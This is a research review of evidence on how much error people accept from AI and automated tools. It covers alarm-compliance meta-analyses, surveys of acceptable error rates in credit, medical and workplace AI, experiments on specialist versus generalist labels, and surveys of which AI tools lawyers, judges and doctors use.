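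A later meta-analysis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and an imperfect aid helped with one of them. As the aids became more accurate, people followed them blindly more often and checked them less. Blind following became more common than checking when about 70% of alarms were correct. When the aid gave no alarm, this happened at about 60%.

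Schuler takes the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check at the right times. The evidence is thin, because the data on checking come from only three studies for alarms and two for the absence of an alarm. The comparison also confuses whether an aid improves performance overall with whether it is worth checking, and both can be true. In the tax example, checking is worthwhile until the tool is about 95% accurate, and a costlier error would raise that threshold.

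People's behaviour also changes more gradually than the formula implies. In *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, an earlier meta-analysis of eight studies, Schuler and Yang found that people blindly followed about 8 percentage points more alarms for every 10-point rise in the share that were correct. A person who followed the formula would ignore every alarm when that share was below her threshold and follow every alarm when it was above. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler reviews, most participants who couldn't check the alarms came close to this, either following at least 90% of them or ignoring at least 90%. The gradual change in the averages may therefore come partly from people who switch abruptly, but at different levels of accuracy.

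## How much error do people say they will accept?

Researchers have also asked people directly how much error they would accept from burglar alarms, credit scores, X-ray software and other specialized systems. The limits people give are often stricter than the systems can meet. Nobody appears to have asked how much error people would accept from both a general assistant and a specialized tool that does the same task. The surveys do show that stated tolerance depends on the kind of error and the purpose of the task. Both can differ between general assistants and specialized tools, so a researcher could easily mistake their effects for an effect of generality.

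### False alarms and missed cases

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey to find out, before a system is built, how accurate people would want it to be. They described an application, such as an electricity monitor that reports which appliance is running, and gave its record in counts. In one scenario, the participant had used a clothes dryer ten times. The monitor recognized eight uses and mistook the other two for a different appliance. It also reported the dryer twice when something else was running.

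Recall is the share of real events that a system catches, which here is 8 out of 10. Precision is the share of its reports that are right. The monitor reported the dryer ten times and was right eight times, so its precision is also 80%. Designers can often raise one at the expense of the other. For example, an alarm that goes off whenever a door opens will catch every burglar who opens a door, but almost all of its alerts will be false.

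Fifty people rated scenarios in which precision and recall each ranged from 50% to 100%. From their ratings, Kay and colleagues estimated a weight, α, for each application. An α of 0 means that people care only about recall, and an α of 1 means that they care only about precision. Of the three kinds of average they tried, the one that best predicted whether people would accept the system was

P^α × R^(1−α)

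where P is precision and R is recall. The table applies this formula to two flawed systems. One catches everything, but half of its reports are false. The other never gives a false report but misses half of the real events.

| Application | α | Score if half the reports are false | Score if it misses half the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home alarm that texts the owner | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
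| App that locates colleagues at work | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Home alarm that calls the police | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The two alarms recognize strangers in the same way. People much preferred false alarms to missed intruders when a false alarm meant only an unnecessary text message, but that preference disappeared when it meant a visit from the police.

The weights are rough estimates because the sample was small and some participants didn't finish. The weight for the texting alarm was 0.30 in one group and 0.42 in another. But the comparison between the alarms is well designed, because only the consequence of an alert changed.

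Two tools can also be equally accurate but make different errors. When Afane and colleagues tested legal tools on unemployment law, Westlaw AI gave many false positives, which lowered its precision, while Lexis+ AI missed some laws, which lowered its recall. A lawyer who needs a complete list would probably prefer the false positives, because she can check and discard them. If she tolerated more errors from a general assistant than from a legal database, it might be because the assistant's errors were easier to discard.

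### Stricter standards than the tools can meet

The largest survey to ask how many errors people would accept comes from Germany. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) is based on interviews with a representative sample of 3,086 people. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many Schufa, a German credit agency, would wrongly assess as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. They asked the same questions about solvent people wrongly assessed as insolvent.

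They then asked about predicting which offenders will reoffend, which job applicants are suitable and which insured people live healthily. Half of the respondents heard that a computer program made these predictions, and the other half heard that a human expert did.

Respondents thought the algorithms were wrong about 20% to 30% of the time but would accept only 5% to 7%. The gap between the two figures was 14 percentage points for credit scoring and 16 to 17 points for job suitability and healthy living. For reoffending, it was 18 points for false alarms and 21 points for missed reoffenders. The error rates respondents expected and would accept did not differ consistently between algorithms and experts.

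Even these low error rates can permit many false alarms. Only about 21 in 1,000 people default on credit in a year. By the respondents' average answers, a credit score would have to catch 20 of those 21, but it could also wrongly flag 58 of the 979 people who would have paid. Only 20 of the 78 people flagged would be real defaulters, a precision of 26%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out, so they might choose a different standard if they saw the consequences.

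Two Nordic surveys found that people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. One took place after new software for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays misclassified its first patient at a hospital in Copenhagen. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the survey of radiology staff, including secretaries, at a morning conference. On average, the 44 people in the analysis said they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. The software's error rate in an earlier test was 13%.

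The researchers left out a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would reduce the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answers about AI.

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. One case described a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain need urgent referral. The nurse refers 84 of every 100 patients who need it and 66 of every 100 who don't. Physicians wanted an AI to refer at least 95 of every 100 patients who need it, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups wanted the AI to cut unneeded referrals from 66 to 50.

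The public's standard is hard to meet because people want both perfect recall and fewer unnecessary referrals. Perfect recall alone would be easy, since a developer could "just make it say that everyone is sick", as Arvidsson says in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

These answers are also stricter than the earlier formula implies. With the nurse as the outside option, switching to an AI that cost no more and made no more unnecessary referrals would be worthwhile once it caught 85 emergencies, compared with the nurse's 84. Someone who insists on 100 would reject an AI that catches 90, leaving six more emergencies without a referral. Respondents may have been describing what they think a hospital owes its patients, or they may have wanted a margin of safety because they doubted the AI's published record.

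Question design may explain why the German survey found no general preference for human error. In Copenhagen, the same people gave a figure for humans and then one for AI, and the Swedish questionnaire stated the human record beside each question. Both designs encouraged respondents to compare humans with AI. In Germany, separate groups answered about algorithms and experts. People might likewise name different figures for a general assistant and a specialized tool if a survey presented them together, even if they apply the same standard when they use either one alone.

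People can explain why they would be stricter with machines. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said human error is understandable but technology in healthcare should work without mistakes. Two also worried that a faulty AI would repeat its mistake across many patients, whereas one radiologist would miss only a few cancers in a day. That would be a good reason to want fewer errors from any widely used system, general or specialized.

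### What people would trade for accuracy

If a survey asks only how many errors are acceptable, respondents can demand fewer without giving up anything else. Conjoint analysis makes the trade-off explicit by asking people to rank or choose between packages of features. Researchers infer from their answers how much each feature matters.

Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of handling their eye scans. The options varied in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%) and in how long the result took (one, two or four days). A human or an AI read the scan, and then a human, an AI or nobody checked it. Among the 181 people who finished, the error rate and the second check each accounted for 34% of the differences in preference. Speed accounted for 21%, and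 whether the first reader was human or AI accounted for 11%.

On average, adding a check by an AI raised an option's score by 2.4 points, while cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised it by 1.8. Patients may have assumed that the stated error rate applied only to the first reader and that the check would catch some of those errors. This fits the earlier calculation, in which good checking greatly reduces the accuracy a tool needs.

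The percentages depend on the options offered. If the error rates had ranged from 5% to 50%, they would probably have mattered more. The volunteers were also unusual, and about half of those who started the survey didn't finish it.

In a conjoint survey of Danes by Ploug and colleagues (2021), the three most important features of medical AI were that a physician remains responsible, that the system can explain its decision, and that it has been tested for discrimination. Accuracy was also among the features but ranked below these three.

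Practical information can also matter to people about as much as accuracy. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, asked 957 patients at a Chinese hospital to choose between hypothetical health chatbots that were right 60% to 100% of the time. The practicality of the information accounted for 28% of the differences in preference, and accuracy for 24%. The women would pay about 10 yuan ($1.40) more a month for perfect accuracy and 11.5 yuan more for very practical information.

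These chatbots were all specialized, but the result suggests why someone might prefer a less accurate general assistant. If its answers fit her situation better, she might be trading some accuracy for usefulness, as she would with any tool.

### Work and personal life

The survey closest to everyday use of AI is *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*. Besanson and Todeschini (2026) surveyed 300 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in September 2024. They asked how important it was that the "AI-powered tools" people used for work gave accurate information or outputs, and repeated the question for personal life. Their main analysis covers the 170 people who answered both questions.

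| Importance of accuracy | At work | In personal life |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| Very or extremely important | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| At least moderately important | 95.3% | 71.2% |

The difference between work and personal life doesn't depend on the cutoff chosen, and it also appears within individuals. Of the 170 people, 29 called accuracy extremely important only at work, and 3 called it extremely important only in personal life.

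Besanson and Todeschini describe the people who chose "extremely important" as requiring high accuracy, but none of those people named an error rate, and the questionnaire did not define accuracy. One person may have meant that every fact must be right, and another that an answer should need little editing. Someone who chose "very important" at work might still want 99% accuracy.

The importance of accuracy is also different from an acceptance threshold. By importance, people probably mean something close to the value of each extra point of accuracy, which in the earlier formula is higher when a right answer brings a larger benefit or a wrong one does more harm. But an employee with no other way to meet a deadline could call accuracy extremely important and still sensibly delegate to a tool that is right 75% of the time.

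The paper's sample numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that about 14% of the 300 respondents skipped each of the two questions. Even if nobody skipped both, at least 215 people should have answered both, not 170. The abstract also gives the wrong test statistic for the main comparison, although the difference is still statistically significant with the right one. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

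The most likely reason for the difference is that mistakes at work tend to have worse consequences, and other people see them. Besanson and Todeschini did not test this, and they note that both categories mix very different tasks. An email to a colleague counts as work, while the overtime worker's tax question counts as personal even though a mistake could lead to a penalty. Stakes also matter within a single job. According to *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, more German surgeons wanted AI to perform at least as well as a highly experienced specialist in supporting treatment decisions than in screening for disease.

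If people use general assistants mostly for low-stakes personal tasks, this difference could make it look as if they accept more errors from a tool because it is an assistant. Suppose people require 90% accuracy for work tasks and 75% for personal ones, whatever the tool. If 80% of the tasks they give an assistant are personal, they will require 78% accuracy from it on average. If only 20% of the tasks they give specialized tools are personal, they will require an average of 87%. The nine-point gap would come entirely from the mix of tasks.

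Some evidence supports this explanation. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, of whom 17% used generative AI only for personal tasks, 3% only for work, and 43% for both. Some people who didn't check its output said they used it for entertainment or nothing important. Others checked because the output was for a client or because a mistake would make them look stupid.

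But the survey counted people rather than tasks, so someone who asked for one recipe and fifty work reports is included in the 43%. It also has no figures for specialized tools, many of which people use in their personal lives too. Besanson and Todeschini's questionnaire gives navigation apps as an example of personal AI, so some of the tolerance they found in personal life may have been for specialized tools.

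### Comparisons that include a general assistant

*Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), a survey of 173 ChatGPT and Google users in the United States, comes closest to asking whether people will accept errors from a general assistant. Respondents were asked whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it was easier to use, "despite incorrect or misleading information". They were also asked the same question with ChatGPT's human-like qualities and its conversational style as the reason.

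The 113 people who used both products daily were mildly willing to put up with errors, averaging about 3.5 for all three reasons on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. The 60 who used Google daily but ChatGPT less often were mildly unwilling, averaging 2.4 for ease of use and 2.7 for the other two reasons.

This doesn't show that generality lowers people's standards, because Google Search, like ChatGPT, covers almost every subject. The people most willing to accept errors may not have expected many, since they rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.3 out of 5 and Google's at 4.2. The statements also combine an advantage with a warning, so someone who agrees may be thinking mainly of the advantage.

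Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive human colleagues more readily because they know and like them. People might also extend some of this forgiveness to a chatbot that converses pleasantly. If so, they should extend it to a specialized chatbot with the same manner, but not to a general system without a conversational interface.

Physicians in the Swedish survey trusted chat-based AI tools about as much as the AI systems that now often interpret ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), according to the University of Gothenburg. Just over seven in ten had tried the chat tools, but few used them for clinical decisions. The comparison is only partial, because the survey measured trust rather than how much error physicians would accept, and the ratings concern different tasks.

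*Switching intention toward conversational AI for health information seeking* examines why people turn to general-purpose chatbots for health information and recommends that future studies compare these chatbots with professional systems.

### Imagined tools and familiar ones

People may also tolerate more error in practice than they say they would. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about handing everyday tasks to hypothetical AI agents, and cautions that their preferences may change once they experience real errors and benefits.

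Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the weather apps and websites they already used, and then to rate one of these again while imagining various rates of error in predicting rain. The researchers had records of the actual forecasts, so they could compare the two sets of ratings at the same accuracy. People rated the real forecasts as more acceptable than the imagined ones, and their ratings of the real forecasts varied less with accuracy.

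Perhaps they had grown used to the errors or had forgotten many of them. They had also chosen these forecasters, and anyone who found one unacceptable would probably have stopped using it. The sample is tiny and little is at stake in a rain forecast, so the effect may be a different size for legal or medical advice.

Even a modest effect of this kind could distort a comparison between general and specialized tools. Many people use ChatGPT every day but have never opened a legal research database. If a survey asked them how many errors they would accept from each, they might be more lenient with ChatGPT simply because they know it and have to imagine the database. Lawyers who use the database every day might be more lenient with the database.

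## Does calling a tool a specialist change how far people trust it?

People often judge the same content more favourably when it comes from something presented as a specialist. Researchers have found this with television sets and shopping sites, but in the largest comparison involving AI, people trusted an "AI nurse" no more than they trusted ChatGPT. All of these experiments measured how good people thought something was, not how accurate it had to be before they would use it, so they are better evidence of people's expectations than of their standards.

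A specialist label is easy to add, even to ordinary ChatGPT. If a worker asking about overtime pay trusts a tool more because of its name, she may overestimate its accuracy.

### Televisions, wine and a robot

The best-known experiment appears in *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University. They put different labels on identical television sets. Some participants watched news on a "News Television" and entertainment on an "Entertainment Television", while others watched both on a "News and Entertainment Television". According to Paul Dourish's review of the book, people who watched the specialist sets found the same news more informative and objective, and the same entertainment more relaxing and enjoyable. People also rated the picture clearer when they believed a specialist had produced the stories, although all the tapes were copies of one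 master.

Reeves and Nass argue that people respond to machines using rules they learned from dealing with other people, even though a television set cannot be an expert on news. The Stanford University News Service described the rule in this case as the belief that "jacks of all trades" are masters of none. *Machines and Mindlessness*, a later review of this research, treats the result as a "premature cognitive commitment", meaning that people accept the label at once and don't reconsider it.

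Dourish doubted that viewers were so unthinking. They may have taken the labels to refer to television networks, an idea that Reeves and Nass supported with a second experiment. In that case, viewers could have been using what they knew about how different networks make news. In *Switching channels*, Leshner, Reeves and Nass (1998) also found that people rated identical news higher when it seemed to come from a specialist channel, which fits both explanations. The ratings of picture quality are harder to explain as reasoning, because viewers could see the picture for themselves.

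In *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, Koh and Sundar (2010) studied this question in online shopping, where a customer might trust wine.com more than costco.com to recommend a wine. They had 140 people shop for wine with the help of a web agent, a program that guides shoppers. When the agent was a specialist, people had more trust in the agent, the website and the product descriptions.

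Koh and Sundar propose that people use an authority heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they take a specialist label as a sign of expertise and accept what the source tells them without examining it closely. The shortcut usually works with people, since a wine merchant probably knows more about wine than a supermarket cashier. It fails when anyone can use the label without having the expertise. If Koh and Sundar are right, a misleading label leads people to expect more accuracy and makes them less likely to check.

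*Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* (Koh and Sundar, 2010) separately varied whether the agent, the website and the computer were labeled as specialists. The labels affected how much the 124 participants trusted what they saw and how long they took to decide, and the effect of one label depended on the others. Each of the eight combinations had only about 15 people, so exactly how the labels interact is uncertain.

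The evidence from robots is even weaker. In *Are specialist robots better than generalist robots?*, Sah, Yoo and Sundar (2011) had a humanoid robot teach 38 people a physical exercise for six minutes. Describing the robot as a specialist or a generalist affected the emotional side of people's trust in it. People who easily become absorbed in an experience were more likely to rate the specialist as more intelligent.

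None of these tasks had a clear right answer. Someone choosing a wine for dinner can't easily tell if the recommendation was wrong, so the specialist label may be the best evidence available. The label might matter less for a tax question, where people can check the answer against the official guidance.

Specialization can also put people off. *Too Narrow to Help?* (Baccelloni, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 705 people, in which shoppers were less willing to accept suggestions from a specialized recommendation program than from a more general one. The shoppers thought the specialized program had narrower knowledge and left them less control. "Specialized" here meant that the program kept closely to a shopper's past preferences, not that it was an expert on a subject. Still, the result shows that people sometimes value breadth as a kind of competence. This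 was especially true of shoppers who knew little about the product.

### Why all-in-one products seem worse

People may also mark down a general product without thinking about experts at all. Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, asked 227 students to rate everyday products such as toothpaste. Toothpaste A prevented cavities, toothpaste B whitened teeth, and toothpaste C did both. The label described cavity prevention in the same words for A and C. Yet when students saw all three products, they gave the specialist an average of 7.59 out of 9 for the first benefit, such as cavity prevention, and the all-in-one product 6.21. (The averages cover five kinds of product.)

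Students rated the all-in-one product, C, lower mainly when it had a direct rival. When they saw C with only B, and no specialist in cavity prevention, C's rating for that benefit rose to 7.24. The comparison with C raised the specialist's rating, which was 7.59 when C was present and 7.10 when students saw only A and B.

Chernev attributes this to a "zero-sum heuristic". People expect the options to be about equally good overall, so they assume an advantage in one respect comes with a disadvantage in another. If C prevented cavities as well as A and also whitened teeth, there would be no reason to buy A. Students could make sense of the choice by assuming C did each job less well. They were not necessarily wrong, because the descriptions didn't include how well any of the products worked.

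A higher price is itself a disadvantage, so people have less need to imagine a weakness. To test this, Chernev asked another 74 students to rate and choose products at different prices. The table shows the average ratings for the first benefit.

| Which product cost more | Specialist's rating | All-in-one's rating | Gap | Choices of the all-in-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.53 | 5.99 | 1.54 | 54% |
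| All-in-one | 7.38 | 6.89 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Specialist | 7.97 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 61% |

A higher price narrowed the gap between the all-in-one product and the specialist by about two-thirds but did not close it, although Kellogg Insight's *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?* (2008) reports that people do not devalue the all-in-one product when it costs more. People may also assume that expensive products are better. Chernev points out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a higher price raised the all-in-one product's rating by 0.90 points and the specialist's by only 0.44. Each price condition had only about 18 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

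The last row most resembles the choice between a free assistant and a paid tax program. If people reason about software as they do about toothpaste, a free tool that does everything will seem too good to be true beside an expensive one that only does taxes, so they will expect it to do taxes less well. Someone who opens ChatGPT without thinking of a tax program doesn't make this comparison, so she may not expect less of it at all.

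The students still chose the all-in-one product most of the time, even though they thought it was worse at each job. Getting both benefits could make up for a little less of each, so they could choose this way without holding all-in-one products to a lower standard. The choices were hypothetical, but a person could prefer a general assistant to a specialized tool for the same reason.

### The AI nurse and ChatGPT

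Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) ran the closest test with AI in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. One person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, another asked whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and a third was considering freezing her eggs.

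The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see advice from only one source: a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They described ChatGPT as able to provide health information but not built for clinical use. The table's ratings of credibility and of whether to follow the advice are for the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort.

| Source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether to follow it (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) |
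|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |

The human nurse did better than both AI sources, but the small differences between ChatGPT and the AI nurse were not statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error, the sample was large enough to make it unlikely that the AI nurse's advice had a true credibility advantage of more than about 0.05 points. Inattention does not explain the result either, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not identify the source.

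Landrum and colleagues expected the description of the AI nurse to make it seem more expert, but it didn't. This may be partly because nobody saw the two AI sources side by side, which fits Chernev's finding that an all-in-one product loses most when it has a direct rival. But participants in the television experiment didn't see both kinds of label either, and they still preferred the specialist sets, so the lack of a comparison is probably not the whole explanation.

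ChatGPT's fame may also have helped it. The researchers had invented the AI nurse, so the study compared an unknown specialist with a general assistant that many participants had used or heard of. The specialist label could have raised trust while the unfamiliar name lowered it. An experiment with two unknown assistants, or with two versions of ChatGPT, would separate these effects.

Alternatively, people may already think general assistants are competent in most fields, including medicine. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 university students in Britain, perceived expertise correlated more strongly with overall trust in ChatGPT (0.55) than predictability, ease of use or transparency did. Some of the correlation may arise because students who trust ChatGPT are readier to call it an expert. If people do see general assistants as experts, a specialist label adds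 less than it did for televisions. They may be right, since general models beat two clinical tools in the tests at NYU Langone.

A general assistant can also seem expert because of how it writes. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed its "thinking" before it answered. When this thinking sounded like an expert's, participants called the chatbot competent, logical and trustworthy, and some were more willing to follow its suggestions. Others felt dismissed, particularly when they had asked about their feelings. An expert manner can therefore raise trust in a chatbot's knowledge but make people less willing to take its advice.

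Whether the advice sounded intuitive mattered about as much as who gave it. Landrum and colleagues wrote intuitive and counterintuitive versions of the advice on cholesterol and chest discomfort. The counterintuitive advice was accurate, but people rated its credibility 3.12 on average, compared with 3.46 for the intuitive advice. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol. Participants seem to have compared the advice with what they already believed, so a label would have less influence. This is a poor way to detect errors, because a wrong answer can sound sensible.

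The label did seem to matter to people who were sceptical of medicine, such as those who said they understood their health better than most doctors. More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent, but scepticism was not significantly related to ratings of ChatGPT's competence. Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it offered medical expertise from outside the medical establishment. The correlation between scepticism and the AI nurse's ratings was weak (0.18), and the analysis was exploratory. Still, specialist labels may affect some people even if the overall average shows no effect.

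Averages can also hide differences between questions. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) used language models to simulate people deciding whether to rely on an AI agent's answer, and varied the agent's label and the question's subject separately. When the answers were worded confidently, one simulated user, Mistral Small, relied almost equally on agents labelled for mathematics and for law, averaged over all the questions. But it relied on an agent about 13 percentage points more when the label matched the question's subject. There are no comparable results from people, so this is only a reason to look for the same pattern in them. It can't explain the AI nurse result, since a nurse's label does match questions about health.

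### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

A familiar institution's name may influence trust more than a specialist label does. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot. The chatbot had the university's logo and colours, but by default it used GPT-4o, the same model as ChatGPT at the time, with no extra training. It was a general assistant with a local name, so the study is about who provides a tool rather than how specialized it is.

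The 116 people who regularly used both chatbots trusted the university's more, with an average trust rating of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also reported noticing fewer hallucinations, meaning false or invented information, in the university's chatbot. Their average agreement with statements about such errors was 3.23 for the university's and 3.85 for ChatGPT.

The university's chatbot was not clearly more accurate than ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate test of 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was slightly better at recognizing false answers, with 71.9% correct compared with 70.1% for ChatGPT. Neither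 result would justify trusting one chatbot's accuracy much more than the other's.

Several things besides the logo could explain why people noticed fewer errors. ChatGPT always displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, while the university's chatbot displayed one only on the login page. People also used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, whereas they used ChatGPT for private purposes too. The survey asked them to consider only work and study, but their private use may still have affected their answers.

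The higher trust may not have been about accuracy either. The chatbots differed most on privacy, with people much less worried about the university's chatbot. The trust questions covered the provider's good intentions and integrity as well as the system's ability, so some people may have trusted the university with their data without thinking its answers were better.

Hannig and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between 70 people who regularly used only the university's chatbot and 217 who regularly used only ChatGPT. As with the toothpastes, the difference appeared when the same people judged both options. However, the two groups had chosen different chatbots, and people tend to use a tool they already trust, which could have hidden a real difference.

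### Expectations and standards

A label can raise the accuracy people expect from a tool without changing the accuracy they require. Suppose the worker with overtime pay will delegate a tax question only to a tool she thinks is right at least 84% of the time, and she thinks ordinary ChatGPT is right 80% of the time. If the name "Tax Assistant" raises her estimate to 88%, she will start delegating. Someone watching her might wrongly conclude that she had lowered her standard.

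Ratings of trust or credibility don't separate what people expect of a tool from what they require of it, because people may rate a tool against what they think it ought to achieve. A participant in the nurse experiment might expect ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time and require 75%, but expect the AI nurse to be right 90% of the time and require 85%. She would expect each source to exceed her requirement by five points, and might call both "moderately credible". Another participant might give the same ratings but expect and require the same of both sources. The result of the experiment is therefore compatible with the specialist label having no effect, or with it raising expectations and standards together.

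People could have a good reason to require more accuracy from a specialist tool even if its errors bother them no more than a general assistant's. If a specialist label persuades the worker in the earlier tax example that she can skip checking the answers, she will need the tool to be more accurate.

There is no direct evidence on whether people judge the same error more harshly when it comes from a specialist. Landrum and colleagues did not show anyone clearly incorrect advice, and Chernev's students rated products without trying them. The university study comes closest. People noticed fewer errors in the chatbot they trusted more, which suggests they were more lenient or less attentive with it. However, they reported checking important information and taking other precautions about equally often with both chatbots, though the questions about caution did not form a reliable scale.

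People may also lose more trust in a specialist after an error, because they expected better. A researcher could test whether the label changes people's standards by adding a wrong answer to the experiment proposed earlier, in which only the description of the tool varies. After seeing the error, participants would say how serious it was and how accurate the tool would have to be for them to use it again. If people who had expected the same accuracy demanded more from the tax tool, the label would have raised their standards, apart from any effect on their expectations.

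## Which do people use when they can have either?

More lawyers use general assistants than use AI tools built for law, and some office workers prefer ChatGPT to specialized software that their employers have bought. But federal judges lean towards legal tools, and at one American hospital seven times as many clinicians relied mainly on OpenEvidence as on ChatGPT. Price, access and the kind of task probably explain much of this variation. The figures don't show that people accept more errors from a general assistant because it is general.

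### Lawyers and judges

8am, which sells payment and practice-management software to law firms, surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. Of these, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work and 42% used AI tools made for law. A year earlier the shares were 31% and 21%, according to ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training*. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers, which means many of them probably choose and pay for their own software.

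At least 30% of respondents used both kinds of tool, because 19% said they never used generative AI, which leaves at most 81% who used either kind (69 + 42 − 81 = 30). The table shows what share of each tool's users used it for a particular task.

| Task | Users of general tools | Users of legal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting correspondence | 58% | 43% |
| General research | 58% | 43% |
| Brainstorming | 54% | 34% |
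| Summarizing documents | 47% | 47% |
| Drafting documents | 43% | 49% |
| Legal research | – | 58% |

People use general tools more than legal tools for letters and ideas, where a legal database offers little advantage. Legal tools are slightly ahead for drafting documents. But because more people have a general tool, about 30% of all respondents drafted documents with one, and about 21% with a legal tool. Some of that 30% had no legal tool, so they weren't choosing between the two.

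The State Bar of Texas, which has no software to promote, got a similar result in its 2026 survey. AI use among Texas attorneys had risen from 30% in 2024 to 62%. Of those who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular legal tool. The share using any legal tool may be well above 30%, since that figure covers only one product. Legal research was the most common use of AI, at 53%, so some attorneys were probably asking ChatGPT legal questions.

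US federal judges, by contrast, were more likely to use legal AI tools than general ones, and used them more often, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey, funded by Northwestern University, went to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that the three most used tools were Westlaw's AI research tools (38%), ChatGPT (about 29%) and CoCounsel (nearly 21%).

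Inexperience with AI is unlikely to be the reason, since 38% of the judges used AI at least weekly outside work and only 22% did so at work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the companies and a belief that their tools are reliable may matter. The judges mainly used AI for legal research, which is what these tools are for. A judge who cites an invented case also makes the mistake in public. The researchers invited judges at random, which makes the sample more representative than most, but only 22% responded, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

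### Doctors

In August 2025, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed all 70 clinicians who looked after inpatients in their department at an Atlanta hospital (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*). Of the 54 who replied, 28 (51.9%) said they used OpenEvidence more than any other AI tool, and only four (7.4%) named ChatGPT. Two named ClinicalKey AI, another clinical tool, and one each named Copilot and Gemini. The other 18 used no AI. The hospital neither endorsed nor blocked any of these tools.

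Bagla and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate preference for medical tools. But they didn't ask how people had found OpenEvidence, and in a single department a few recommendations could account for much of its lead. A medical label alone was evidently not enough to attract users, since so few people mainly used ClinicalKey AI. It requires a paid subscription, while OpenEvidence is free to verified professionals.

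EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a larger survey, of 1,165 physicians in seven countries in March 2026, but doesn't name its sponsor. Of those surveyed, 83% used ChatGPT, 50% Gemini, 36% OpenEvidence and 32% UpToDate's AI search. The ChatGPT figure may include versions designed for clinicians, which this report counts as specialized tools.

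The two surveys can both be right because their questions differed. In Atlanta each person named one tool, but physicians in the larger survey could name several, so the four percentages add up to 201%. A doctor who looks up every drug dose in OpenEvidence and asks ChatGPT to polish one email would count once for each tool in the larger survey. That survey also covered Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany and Italy, but OpenEvidence markets its tool only to professionals in the United States.

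The expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment from April 2026 with 101 US physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six patients, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. For two patients they could use only conventional resources, with no AI. For two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, a general model, and for the last two they could use anything they liked.

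OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that the physicians had chosen its tool more often than "every other external AI chatbot combined", by 22.3% to 19.8%. The physicians wrote 202 free-choice plans, so the percentages represent 45 and 40 plans. A difference of five plans could easily be due to chance, and physicians could name more than one resource for a plan.

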